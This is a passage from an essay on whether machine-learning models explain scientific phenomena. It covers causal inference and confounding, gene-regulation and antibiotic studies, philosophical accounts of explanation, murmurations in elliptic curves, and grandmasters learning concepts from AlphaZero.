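| Planet | Push it sideways | It follows a new orbit | It continues along the old ellipse |
| Cell | Switch off a gene | The genes it controls respond | Genes that usually vary respond |
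| Kinase | Fill the pocket | ATP no longer fits there | ATP stays where kinases usually hold it |

Using the substitute as a baseline, as Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did with their sum and their average, shows how much of a model's score it can explain. Measuring how well a repeat of the experiment predicts the original is also useful, because no model can be expected to do better than that.

If the predictions don't follow the change, the model may lack the mechanism, or it may contain the relevant information but not use it for the new task. The Othello transformer did poorly on the inductive bias probe but well at counting pieces. Testing several tasks with different amounts of fine-tuning data helps distinguish the two possibilities.

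How much a successful test shows depends on how different the intervention was from those in the training data. A model trained on thousands of interventions may have seen one much like the test case, so researchers should report how accuracy varies with distance from the nearest training example. If accuracy falls to the baseline as soon as test cases stop resembling the training examples, the model has probably memorized responses. A model that has learned the mechanism should remain accurate farther from the training data, though it too can fail when the intervention introduces something the data never included, such as a sun with a different mass.

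## Testing whether the pattern is a cause

Hospital files, photographs and genome surveys mostly record observations rather than experiments. A model trained on them may find a real pattern, in the right organ and in a form that people can describe, that still has no effect on the disease it predicts. A drug company that wants to act on the pattern needs to know what would happen if a drug changed it.

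### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Let M be a marker, such as a protein in the blood, and D a disease.

1. Seeing: how common is the disease among people who have the marker? The answer is P(D | M), the probability of D given M.
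2. Doing: how common would the disease be if someone gave the marker to everyone? Pearl writes this as P(D | do(M)).
3. Imagining otherwise: would a patient who has both the marker and the disease have stayed well without the marker? Pearl's notation is P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′), the chance that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. A shop's sales records show how much customers bought when the price was high, but not how much they would buy if the shop doubled the price tomorrow, because earlier price rises may have come at unusual times. The shop could find out by experimenting with prices. But the experiment still couldn't show what a particular customer would have done last week at another price, because that week can't be repeated.

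*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places most ordinary machine learning on the first level. Its example of the second level is a program that tries actions and learns from the results.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose half of all people carry a hidden factor U, such as an unrecognised infection. The marker appears in 80 per cent of people with U and 20 per cent of those without it. The disease strikes 50 per cent of people with U and 10 per cent of those without it. The marker has no effect on the disease. Among 1,000 people, the numbers are:

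| | Marker, ill | Marker, well | No marker, ill | No marker, well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with U | 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| 500 without U | 10 | 90 | 40 | 360 |
| All 1,000 | 210 | 290 | 90 | 410 |

Of the 500 people with the marker, 210 (42 per cent) are ill, compared with 90 (18 per cent) of the 500 without it. But if a treatment gave everyone the marker, or removed it from everyone, U would not change, and 300 of the 1,000 people (30 per cent) would still be ill.

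In a second world there is no hidden factor. Half of all people have the marker by chance, and the marker itself raises the risk of disease from 18 to 42 per cent. The bottom row of the table is the same as before, but giving everyone the marker would now raise the rate of disease to 42 per cent, and removing it from everyone would lower the rate to 18 per cent.

A third possibility is that the disease produces the marker. If 30 per cent of people fall ill, and the marker then appears in 70 per cent of the ill and 41 per cent of the well, the bottom row is the same again, but changing the marker would not affect the disease.

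A model fitted to M and D alone can learn only from the bottom row, so it will predict 42 and 18 per cent in all three worlds and pass a held-out test in each. Sampling a billion people would only make the estimates of the same four numbers more precise.

The data do limit what the illness rate could be if everyone had the marker. The 210 people who are already ill with it would presumably still be ill, while the 500 who lack it might all be ill or all be well. The rate would therefore be between 21 and 71 per cent, a range that a larger sample would not narrow.

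An observed pattern can also suggest the opposite of the true effect. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe a hypothetical drug. Of the patients who take it, 74 per cent survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. But if doctors gave it to everyone, only 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if they gave it to no one. The drug saves the quarter of patients who have a natural resistance to the disease and kills everyone else. Doctors mostly prescribe it for high blood pressure, which only resistant patients develop, so it mostly reaches the people it helps.

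A network trained on these patients' records would correctly learn that the drug predicts survival, but a health service that then gave the drug to everyone would do great harm. A third-level analysis of the same patients shows that only about 2 per cent of those who died without the drug would have lived if they had taken it, so the doctors were choosing well whom to treat.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

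Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such cases are common. They describe a system by a *structural causal model*, which lists the mechanism that sets each variable from other variables and from background factors. An intervention replaces one mechanism with a fixed value and leaves the rest unchanged. They show that for any such system, there is another that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. Observations alone therefore never fully determine the effects of interventions.

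The first half of the proof works like the example above. If the observed variables depend on one another, a mathematician can always construct a system in which a single hidden factor produces the whole pattern and none of the variables affects another. If the variables don't affect one another, the mathematician can add an effect that doesn't change the data. In one example, half of the patients who took a treatment recovered, and so did half of those who didn't, so the data show no association. Yet giving the treatment to everyone would raise recovery to 75 per cent, because the quarter of all patients whom it would save didn't take it.

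According to the full theorem, which covers all three levels, a lower level almost never determines everything on a higher one. "Almost never" means that if someone drew causal models at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of drawing one where a lower level did so would be zero. Exceptions exist between doing and imagining otherwise, for example when one variable copies another.

The theorem allows researchers to draw causal conclusions from observations if they add causal assumptions, but they can't get those assumptions from the same data. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a related result and conclude that no statistical test can verify an assumption strong enough to justify such conclusions in general. Support for the assumptions has to come from other knowledge. For example, biologists know that a disease in middle age can't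 change the genes a patient inherited, which they couldn't have learned from a survey of M and D.

In 2008 the journalist Chris Anderson argued in *Wired* that large datasets would let scientists make do with correlations. *A new kind of science* (Hansen and Succi, 2026) returns to the question and favours combining machine learning with simulations based on physical insight. The theorem supports this view for questions about what an intervention would do, because answering them requires a causal assumption that no amount of data can replace.

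### Randomised experiments

Even a billion records could not tell the two worlds apart. The most reliable way to do so is to set the marker by a coin toss. The toss replaces whatever normally determines who has the marker, so U is about equally common in the two groups. About 30 per cent of each group will fall ill in the first world, while the rates will be 42 and 18 per cent in the second. With 200 people in each group, chance would typically shift the difference by four or five percentage points, so a gap of 24 points would be unmistakable.

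Trials also rely on assumptions. The treatment must change the marker and nothing else that affects the disease, the participants must take it, and they must resemble the people to whom doctors will apply the result. A trial is often impossible, for example when it would require randomly assigning people to have an infection for thirty years.

### Adjusting for measured confounders

If researchers have measured U, they can compare people with the same value of U and then average the results. The formula is

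P(D | do(M)) = Σ<sub>u</sub> P(D | M, u) P(u)

In the first world, people with the marker have a risk of 0.5 if they carry U and 0.1 if they don't. Half the population carries U, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.30, and it gives the same result for people without the marker. The raw figure was 42 per cent because 80 per cent of people with the marker carry U, so the 0.5 risk had a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5.

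The formula is correct only if U is the sole confounder and the disease doesn't affect the marker. Pearl points out that in a case like this, the data can neither confirm nor refute those assumptions. Researchers have to judge them from what they know about the subject.

Adjusting for a badly measured confounder can leave most of the bias in place. If a test for U is wrong for one person in five, adjusting for the test result gives rates of about 39 and 21 per cent, which leaves 18 points of the original 24-point spurious gap. Researchers can therefore truthfully say they "adjusted for infection" and still report an effect that doesn't exist.

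Adjusting for every available variable does not solve the problem, because adjusting for some variables creates associations. Suppose the marker and the disease are unrelated, but a hospital admits only people who have at least one of them. Every inpatient without the marker must then have the disease, so the two appear strongly linked among inpatients. Statisticians call a variable that two others both influence, such as admission here, a *collider*. Adjusting for a step between cause and effect is also a mistake. If the marker causes the disease by narrowing the arteries, comparing only people with equally narrow arteries will hide the effect.

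### Inherited variants and HDL cholesterol

Each parent passes on one of their two copies of each gene more or less at random, so biologists can use inheritance as a natural experiment. Suppose a variant raises the share of people with the marker from 50 to 60 per cent. In the first world, 30 per cent of both carriers and non-carriers fall ill. In the second, 30 per cent of non-carriers and 32.4 per cent of carriers fall ill. Dividing the 2.4-point difference in disease by the 10-point difference in the marker gives 0.24, the marker's true effect of 24 percentage points.

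Since the variant moves the marker only slightly, researchers would need about 22,000 people in each group to see the effect as clearly as in the trial of 400. They also have to assume that the variant affects the disease only through the marker, although many genes have several effects, and that carriers don't otherwise differ from other people, for example in ancestry.

HDL cholesterol, the "good" cholesterol, is the best-known case in which this method contradicted a strong association. People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, and doctors still use it to predict who is at risk. In 2012 the geneticist Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a variant of the gene *LIPG* that raises HDL cholesterol and leaves other known risk factors about the same. Based on the association, carriers should have had 0.87 times the usual odds of a heart attack. They had 0.99 times the usual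 odds, and the 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.88 to 1.11, narrowly excludes the expected figure.

Drug trials suggested the same conclusion, but they also show how hard it is to change one thing at a time. Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by about 70 per cent, but more people died among those who took it. It also raised blood pressure, so the trial was a poor test of HDL alone. Dalcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by about a third, changed LDL ("bad") cholesterol very little, and made no difference to heart disease. Anacetrapib prevented some heart attacks, but probably because it also lowered LDL cholesterol.

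These results concern the amount of cholesterol that HDL particles carry, and the particles may still protect the heart in some way that this measurement misses. A model trained on blood tests to predict heart disease would have relied on HDL cholesterol, and attribution would have correctly identified it as a useful predictor. But a company that chose it as a drug target for that reason would have lost a great deal of money, as several companies did on drugs to raise HDL cholesterol.

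### Learned models built for causal questions

Learned models can do some of the adjustment. In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, the philosopher Stefan Buijsman argues that they can yield causal explanations if researchers build them for that purpose. He divides the task into two steps, first drawing a graph of which variables influence which, then estimating how strong each influence is.

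For the second step he recommends *double machine learning*, which is useful when there are many confounders with complicated effects. In its simplest form it assumes

y = θT + g(X) + E<sub>1</sub>

T = m(X) + E<sub>2</sub>

where y is the outcome, T the treatment, X the confounders and θ the effect of interest. E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub> are noise. One model predicts the treatment from the confounders and another predicts the outcome from them. The researchers subtract both predictions from the measured values and see whether the remainders go together. In the first of the two worlds, some people have the marker although their value of U made it unlikely, and these people are no more often ill than their value of U would suggest. The method therefore correctly estimates an effect of zero, provided that X includes U.

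Buijsman's main example is a study of chemicals that disperse oil spills. The researchers used double machine learning to estimate that dispersants speed up the breakdown of oil by making oil-eating microbes more abundant and more productive. The dispersants helped in salty water but did harm in water with little salt. Buijsman counts this as a genuine explanation obtained through machine learning. But the researchers drew the causal graph themselves before fitting any model, so a confounder missing from it could have distorted every estimate.

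Programs can also propose the graph. Some test which variables become independent once others are held fixed, and remove the corresponding arrows. This fails with only two variables, because the data fit an arrow in either direction. Other programs search for the graph that best reproduces the data, and they always return an answer. Buijsman reports the results of running one of these 100 times on the same dataset. It found one true arrow in 54 runs and reversed it in 35, but it included one false arrow in 95, so consistency between runs was not evidence that an arrow was true.

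Buijsman is more cautious about ordinary predictive models, which include most of the models scientists use as microscopes. New techniques can extract a small set of cause-and-effect equations from a large network, but these equations describe dependencies inside the network. If applied to the pneumonia network that rated patients with asthma as low-risk, such a technique would extract an equation in which asthma prevents death from pneumonia. He regards the extracted equations as candidates to refine through experiments that intervene on the proposed causes.

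### From a network to an edited genome

A study of DNA tested such candidates experimentally. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each recognises a short sequence called a motif. Biologists had long suspected that the arrangement of motifs matters, but had struggled to find the rules.

Avsec, Weilert and colleagues measured where four transcription factors bind in mouse embryonic stem cells (*Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, 2021). They trained a network, BPNet, to predict the amount of binding at every letter in 147,974 stretches of DNA, each 1,000 letters long. On chromosomes held out of training, BPNet located the peaks of binding about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It was worse than a repeat at predicting the total amount of binding in a stretch, with a correlation with the measurements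 of 0.62, compared with 0.94 for the repeat.

Simply counting motifs would have been misleading. When Avsec and colleagues listed the most common exact distances between pairs of motifs, 83 per cent came from the remains of ancient viruses that had copied themselves around the genome. These pairs inherited their spacing from a common ancestor, so its frequency is not evidence that it affects binding.

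The researchers therefore experimented on the model. They placed one motif in random DNA, recorded the height of the predicted peak, and then added a second motif at various distances. Two predictions stood out:

- The transcription factor Nanog binds more strongly when a second motif lies at certain distances, which recur about every 10.5 letters. DNA completes a turn about that often, so the favoured motifs sit on the same side of the helix.
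- A motif for another factor, Sox2, helps Nanog to bind nearby, but a Nanog motif doesn't help Sox2.

The 10.5-letter rhythm also appeared in the spacing of Nanog motifs across the genome and in the binding measurements, so it was not an artifact of BPNet. But all the evidence about real cells was still observational.

Avsec and colleagues then used CRISPR to change two letters of either the Sox2 motif or the Nanog motif in one region of the cells' DNA that contained both. Breaking the Sox2 motif abolished Sox2 binding there, nearly eliminated Nanog binding beside it, and weakened Nanog binding at the Nanog motif. Breaking the Nanog motif did not change Sox2 binding but reduced Nanog binding in the surrounding DNA. BPNet had predicted all of these effects, and the results were consistent across three independently grown cell lines for each edit.

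This is strong evidence that Sox2 binding helps Nanog bind and not the reverse, at least in that region. It is weaker evidence for the spacing rule, because the edits destroyed motifs without moving them. Biologists could test the rule by inserting five letters between two motifs, which would turn one to the opposite side of the helix, and comparing the effect with that of inserting ten or eleven letters, which would return it to its original side. The rule's physical basis is also unclear. Nanog proteins might touch their neighbours, or Nanog might bind more readily to the exposed side of DNA wound around its packing proteins.

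Researchers have since applied such models on a much larger scale. *JASPAR 2026*, a new release of a motif database, takes motifs for 240 human transcription factors from BPNet models and checks them against test-tube evidence. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* uses a related model to run virtual experiments on 138 pairs of motifs in 189 cell types. These virtual experiments still need support from at least a sample of real edits in cells.

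### Finding antibiotics and how they work

Causes are easier to identify in antibiotic research because the training data usually come from interventions. *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* describes a project in which researchers tested 39,312 compounds for their effects on bacteria and human cells. The researchers chose which compound went into each dish, so a compound's association with dying bacteria was already evidence that it killed them. Networks trained on these results then predicted the effects of 12,076,365 new compounds.

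Felix Wong and colleagues (2024), who ran the project, also used a program to find the part of each molecule that accounted for a favourable prediction. They grouped promising compounds into structural classes by these parts and tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Those that worked against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* belonged to the proposed classes more often than chance would explain. One class killed strains resistant to standard antibiotics and reduced infections in mice.

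The networks had narrowed twelve million candidates to a few hundred and suggested which part of the molecule mattered, but they had not shown how the compounds kill bacteria. Laboratory work indicated that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force, a gradient across the bacterial membrane that the cell needs to produce energy, while largely sparing human membranes. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong calls the evidence for this "pretty strong". Chemists can test whether the highlighted part is responsible by altering only that part and seeing whether the activity disappears.

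In 2025, the biochemist Jon Stokes and colleagues described enterololin, a compound that kills *E. coli* and its relatives but spares many other gut bacteria. They found it by screening thousands of molecules in the laboratory and used a learned model at a later stage. Given the compound's structure, the model, DiffDock, which predicts where a small molecule will attach to a protein, predicted that enterololin would attach to LolCDE, a group of proteins that moves fatty proteins towards the bacterium's outer membrane.

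To test DiffDock's prediction that enterololin targets LolCDE, the researchers exposed bacteria to the drug until some became resistant, and found most of the mutations in the genes for LolCDE. If the drug worked somewhere else, changes to LolCDE would be unlikely to protect the bacteria. The researchers also used CRISPR to turn down the LolCDE genes, and the results were again consistent with the prediction. DiffDock's suggestion saved them from searching among thousands of proteins, but they still needed experiments to check it, because a wrong suggestion would have looked just as definite.

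### A network inside a mechanism

In these studies, researchers use the model to generate hypotheses and then test them by experiment. Fridolin Gross, in *The Explanatory Role of Machine Learning in Molecular Biology*, describes a closer integration, in which the network becomes part of the causal account. Gross objects that philosophers usually treat machine learning and traditional modelling as competing approaches, although biologists often combine them.

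MicroRNAs are short molecules, about 22 letters long, that attach to the messages a cell makes from its genes and cause the cell to destroy those messages. How much a microRNA reduces a gene's activity depends on how tightly it binds to the message. In 2019 David Bartel's group at MIT measured how tightly six microRNAs bind to 262,144 short target sequences. Predictions based on the chemistry of matching letters fit the measurements poorly, because the protein that carries the microRNA changes how it binds.

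The group therefore fitted a network to predict how tightly a microRNA binds a message from their two sequences. A second model, made of ordinary equations, described microRNAs attaching to messages, coming off again and speeding up the messages' destruction. It used the network's predictions to calculate how far each gene's activity would fall. The group fitted both models together, using the binding measurements and experiments in which they had added large amounts of a chosen microRNA to human cells. The combined model did 50 per cent better than the best earlier method on new microRNAs and another type of human cell.

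Gross argues that the network adds to the explanation because its output is a quantity with a definite causal role. Biologists would accept the same account if every figure had been measured in a test tube, although a measurement wouldn't explain the tightness of binding either. A critic might call the account incomplete until someone replaces the network with the causes of binding, but Gross replies that explanations in every field stop at some level. Biologists who study gene regulation don't explain it in terms of particle physics, and most don't need to know the forces between individual letters.

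Another objection comes from climate science, where networks used to approximate small-scale processes such as cloud formation failed at temperatures outside their training data. Gross thinks microRNAs are safer because the possibilities are finite. Humans have at most about 2,000 microRNAs, and there are some 17 million possible 12-letter targets, which makes about 34 billion pairs. That is far too many to measure, but the network never has to make predictions outside that set. The argument is reasonable for binding in one kind of organism but weaker for whole cells, where conditions can vary without limit. Gross also accepts that the model may not carry over to species with a different carrier protein.

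The causal structure here came from the biologists. They knew that microRNAs act by binding, wrote equations for it, and changed the amount of microRNA in living cells to check the consequences. The network supplied numbers that nobody could have measured one by one. Gross makes a good argument that such numbers belong in a causal explanation, but it doesn't extend to a network fitted to retinal photographs, because nobody yet has a mechanism that the network's output could fit into.

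## Deciding whether the phenomenon has been explained

Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation has to include a mechanism, or even a cause. The same learned model can therefore count as an explanation on one account and not on another, so it helps to ask what someone means when they say that a model explains a phenomenon.

### Laws and the flagpole

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that scientists explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. Suppose a 10-metre flagpole stands on level ground and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. We can explain why the flagpole's shadow is about 17.3 metres long by deducing its length, 10/tan 30°, from these circumstances and the law that light travels in straight lines.

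The same equation also works backwards. Given the sun's angle and a shadow of 17.3 metres, anyone can deduce that the pole is 10 metres high. This deduction from the same law is just as valid, but the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height. The pole is that high because somebody made it that high. Philosophers usually credit this objection to Sylvain Bromberger, and most of them think it shows that deducing a fact from laws isn't enough to explain it.

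A learned model supplies something like the deduction, since anyone with the parameters and a photograph can calculate the output, but it doesn't supply the laws. The retina model of Korot and colleagues was less accurate at a London eye hospital, and a law should hold in any clinic. The model also predicts a patient's sex from the retina, but the retina doesn't determine the patient's sex, just as a shadow doesn't determine the height of the pole that casts it.

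### Causes, mechanisms and unification

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) deals with the flagpole by asking what would happen if someone intervened. A taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but lengthening the shadow by tilting the ground would not change the pole's height. On this view, to explain an outcome is to show how it would have differed if something else had been different. Explanation is also a matter of degree, because a relation may hold under a wide range of interventions or only a few. A model fitted to observations can suggest an intervention, but someone still has to carry it out, as Avsec and colleagues did when they edited the DNA of mouse cells.

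Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000) that biologists explain a phenomenon by describing the organised parts and activities that produce it. This standard is stricter than Woodward's, as the DNA edits show. The edits are strong evidence that the protein Sox2 helps the protein Nanog to bind nearby, but they don't show how Sox2 acts on Nanog or the DNA to do this.

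Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher proposed in the 1970s and 1980s that explanations reduce the number of facts people have to accept separately. Newton's theory is the standard example, because it covers falling apples, tides and planets with the same few laws. A neural network can also cover many cases, but seldom so economically. The retina network of Poplin and colleagues had about 77 parameters for every patient in its training data. That ratio is a little misleading, because many of the parameters are probably redundant and a photograph contains far more than 77 numbers. The network also worked on new patients, so it did more than memorize its training cases. But nobody has yet found a few principles in it that cover the cases it handles.

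### Foreseeing consequences without the calculation

These accounts mostly leave out the people who receive the explanation. Krenn and colleagues recount that Hempel regarded understanding as a psychological by-product of science, with no place in the philosophy of science. Some physicists took understanding more seriously. Lord Kelvin's test of understanding was whether one could make a mechanical model, and Erwin Schrödinger wanted to be able to visualise a process.

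Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks treat models, pictures and unification as tools that may or may not help a particular group of scientists. They define understanding by what the scientists can then do. Their account has two criteria:

1. Scientists can understand a phenomenon P if there is an intelligible theory T of P.
2. Scientists working in a particular context find T intelligible when they are able to "recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations".

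The theory that a gas consists of moving molecules meets the second criterion because a physicist can see, without solving an equation, that heating a gas in a sealed container must raise its pressure. The molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often. De Regt later added that the explanation must fit the evidence and be consistent. Without that condition, an astrologer who can easily foresee what astrology implies would count as understanding people's characters.

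Krenn and colleagues chose this account because it can be used as a test. Researchers could describe unmeasured cases to specialists, ask them to predict the direction of the outcome and explain why, and then run the experiment. The predictions should be checked against the experiment rather than against the model's output, because specialists who can predict only the model's output understand the model but may still be wrong about the world.

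AlphaFold fails this test so far, because biologists who want another protein's shape still have to run the program. The retina result fails too, because nothing people learned about telling men's eyes from women's would let them predict how a hormone treatment would change a retina.

The result of the test depends on who takes it. Georgescu stresses in *Science Needs Scientists* that intelligibility depends on the skills of the scientists who use a theory as well as on the theory itself. By that standard, a theory that one generation can't understand may be intelligible to the next.

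### Murmurations in elliptic curves

A pattern in number theory found through machine learning has since been partly derived from known mathematics. The case is useful because the data don't come from cameras or clinics, which can introduce confounding factors.

An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² + y = x³ − x. Number theorists want to know how many solutions it has in whole numbers and fractions. This one has infinitely many, while y² + y = x³ + x² + x has only two. A curve's *rank* is 0 if it has finitely many solutions and at least 1 if it has infinitely many. Loosely, a higher rank means a larger set of solutions. Nobody has an algorithm that is known to find the rank of every curve.

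Counting solutions among remainders is much easier. For a prime number p, a pair (x, y) counts as a solution if both sides of the equation leave the same remainder when divided by p. For p = 3, x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2. The right side of the first equation, x³ − x, is always a multiple of 3. The left side, y² + y, is 0, 2 or 6, which is a multiple of 3 when y is 0 or 2. Each of the three values of x therefore goes with two values of y, which makes six solutions.

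A curve has roughly p solutions of this kind, and number theorists record the shortfall:

a<sub>p</sub> = p − (number of solutions)

Here a<sub>3</sub> = 3 − 6 = −3. Curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions, so their a<sub>p</sub> tend to be negative. Adding up a<sub>p</sub> for every prime below 100 gives −14 for the first curve, which has rank 1, and +31 for the second, which has rank 0.

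He, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a less expected finding in *Murmurations*. They had fitted logistic regression to lists of a<sub>p</sub>, and the fitted model classified curves as rank 0 or rank 1 with a precision of 0.961. This suggested that the two groups had different typical values of a<sub>p</sub>, so for each prime they averaged a<sub>p</sub> over many curves of similar *conductor*, a whole number that measures a curve's complexity. The table gives some of their averages for conductors between 200 and 400, with curves that share all their a<sub>p</sub> counted as one.

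| Prime | Average a<sub>p</sub>, even rank | Average a<sub>p</sub>, odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 31 | −0.27 | −1.05 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 73 | −1.04 | −0.34 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

The odd-rank average rises above zero near 53 and then falls again, although one would expect it to stay negative. The even-rank average does roughly the opposite. On a plot with many more curves, the two waves resemble a flock of starlings, so their discoverers called them *murmurations*. The waves keep their shape for curves with conductors from 10,000 to 20,000, but the peaks are at primes about twice as large as for curves with conductors from 5,000 to 10,000, even though the two groups share no curves.

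The learned model's contribution here was limited to giving people a reason to compute an average that nobody had thought to compute. Attribution methods applied to more complicated models also detect murmurations, but a formula that number theorists already knew dominates their output. Experts told He and colleagues that mathematicians could have spotted the pattern in data from the 1950s.

### A theorem for a related family

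In *Murmurations*, Zubrilina (2023) derived the pattern for *modular forms*, highly symmetrical functions, each with a list of coefficients. Every elliptic curve has a matching modular form whose coefficients include the curve's a<sub>p</sub> and whose *level* equals the curve's conductor. Each form also has a *root number* ε of +1 or −1. For elliptic curves, number theorists expect ε to be +1 when the rank is even and −1 when it is odd.

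Take a large prime P and average ε × a<sub>P</sub> over all the forms whose level is close to X. Zubrilina's theorem covers levels that no square number above 1 divides. In the case that corresponds to elliptic curves (forms of *weight* 2), the average approaches a function of the ratio y = P/X alone. With rounded constants, it is

M(y) = 3.97 Σ<sub>r</sub> ν(r)√(4y − r²) + 7.86√y − 17.03y

The sum covers the whole numbers r from 1 up to 2√y, and ν(r) is a fixed correction, with ν(1) = 1 and ν(2) ≈ 1.57. At y = 0.5, only r = 1 contributes, so M = 3.97 + 5.56 − 8.52, or about 1.0. Other values show the wave:

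| y = P/X | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M(y) | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −2.3 | 1.7 |

The proof uses a *trace formula*, which turns the sum over all forms into a sum of class numbers. A class number counts the essentially different expressions ax² + bxy + cy² that have the same discriminant, b² − 4ac. For a form of level N, the discriminants in the formula are r²N² − 4PN. Only negative discriminants contribute, so r must be less than 2√(P/N). As y = P/N grows, new terms enter the sum at y = 1/4, 1, 9/4 and so on, and each new term puts a kink in the curve.

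A class number is, on average, roughly proportional to the square root of the discriminant's size, and here that square root is N√(4y − r²). The number of forms at level N also grows roughly in proportion to N. Dividing the class number by the number of forms cancels N and leaves only y, which is why the waves keep their shape when the level changes.

This is an explanation in Hempel's sense, because the pattern follows from general truths. It also passes de Regt and Dieks's test, because a mathematician who knows the argument can say without calculating that doubling the levels will move every kink to primes about twice as large. But it isn't a causal explanation in Woodward's sense, because nobody can intervene on a prime number. Woodward's account is a good guide for biology and medicine, but mathematicians evidently explain things in other ways.

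The proof also needed repairs. Nelson, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *On murmurations*, found that Zubrilina had misplaced a factor in the trace formula and then left it out of the estimates. The factor equals 1 for weight 2, so the omission affected only other weights. They corrected the proof of the theorem and replaced a faulty argument for a further result, which no longer needs the Riemann hypothesis, unproved at the time. They could do this because the proof sets out each step for others to check, which a network that made a comparable mistake would not do.

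### What remains unexplained about elliptic curves

The theorem doesn't explain the original pattern. Only a very sparse subset of weight-2 modular forms comes from elliptic curves, and Zubrilina points out that the curve in the theorem doesn't match the elliptic-curve data. The pattern also nearly vanishes if one sorts elliptic curves by *height* (the size of the numbers in their equations) instead of by conductor.

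*Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025) explains why proofs came first for modular forms. Trace formulas can calculate averages over a whole family of modular forms, which includes far more than the elliptic curves. Alex Cowan's *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) called the original observations "mysterious" and said that no theorem, conjecture or rough argument predicted them. Cowan derived a form of murmurations for elliptic curves sorted by height, but only by assuming unproved conjectures. In November 2026 there was still no proven formula for elliptic curves, according to *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026).

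*Variations on murmurations* (Martin, 2025) lists several other families of mathematical objects that show the same pattern. This is some evidence of a common source, and a proof covering all these families would unify them in Friedman and Kitcher's sense.

For elliptic curves, mathematicians know that the pattern is real, can describe it precisely and can predict where it will appear in new data, but they can't yet explain why it exists. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) counts the pattern as the first conjecture raised with AI's help that is still open and still occupies serious number theorists. It also argues that accurate predictions without interpretation are not mathematics.

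### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Number theorists could investigate murmurations because the pattern was easy to state. A model may also contain patterns that people have no words for. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity, although the program had never seen a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that humans lacked.

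They treated a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity. For a given position, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. Let z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> be the network's activity after t moves of the chosen continuation, and z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> its activity after t moves of a rejected one. A program then searched for the v that makes

|v<sub>1</sub>| + |v<sub>2</sub>| + … + |v<sub>n</sub>|

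as small as possible while keeping v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for every t. The result is a sparse direction that is stronger all along the chosen plan than along the rejected one. A similar search, with the inequality reversed, found concepts that AlphaZero's plans avoid.

Most of these directions were no use for teaching. The researchers collected positions that illustrated each concept and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in such positions. They kept a concept only if it suited this procedure and the training improved the earlier version's play in other positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also discarded 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from human games could reproduce them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could.

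Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then worked through puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles without a name or description of the concept, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
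|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these results, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, can't give a standard error much below 0.3. At about 0.3, the gain would still be more than two and a half standard errors, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

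It's less clear what the grandmasters had learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted them to look for stranger moves. The later puzzles may also have been easier. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves on unrelated concepts would have helped to settle this, but four grandmasters were too few to divide into groups. The researchers did run a similar test on the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved much less when they trained it on random positions.

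One puzzle shows why these concepts are hard to put into words. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so in one line of play White could later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Chess players know each of these ideas separately. Schut and colleagues admit it's not obvious what this puzzle has in common with others on the same concept.

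This is a partial success by de Regt and Dieks's standard. The grandmasters could predict more of AlphaZero's choices without running it, but they had no theory they could have written down and passed on.

### From chess to science

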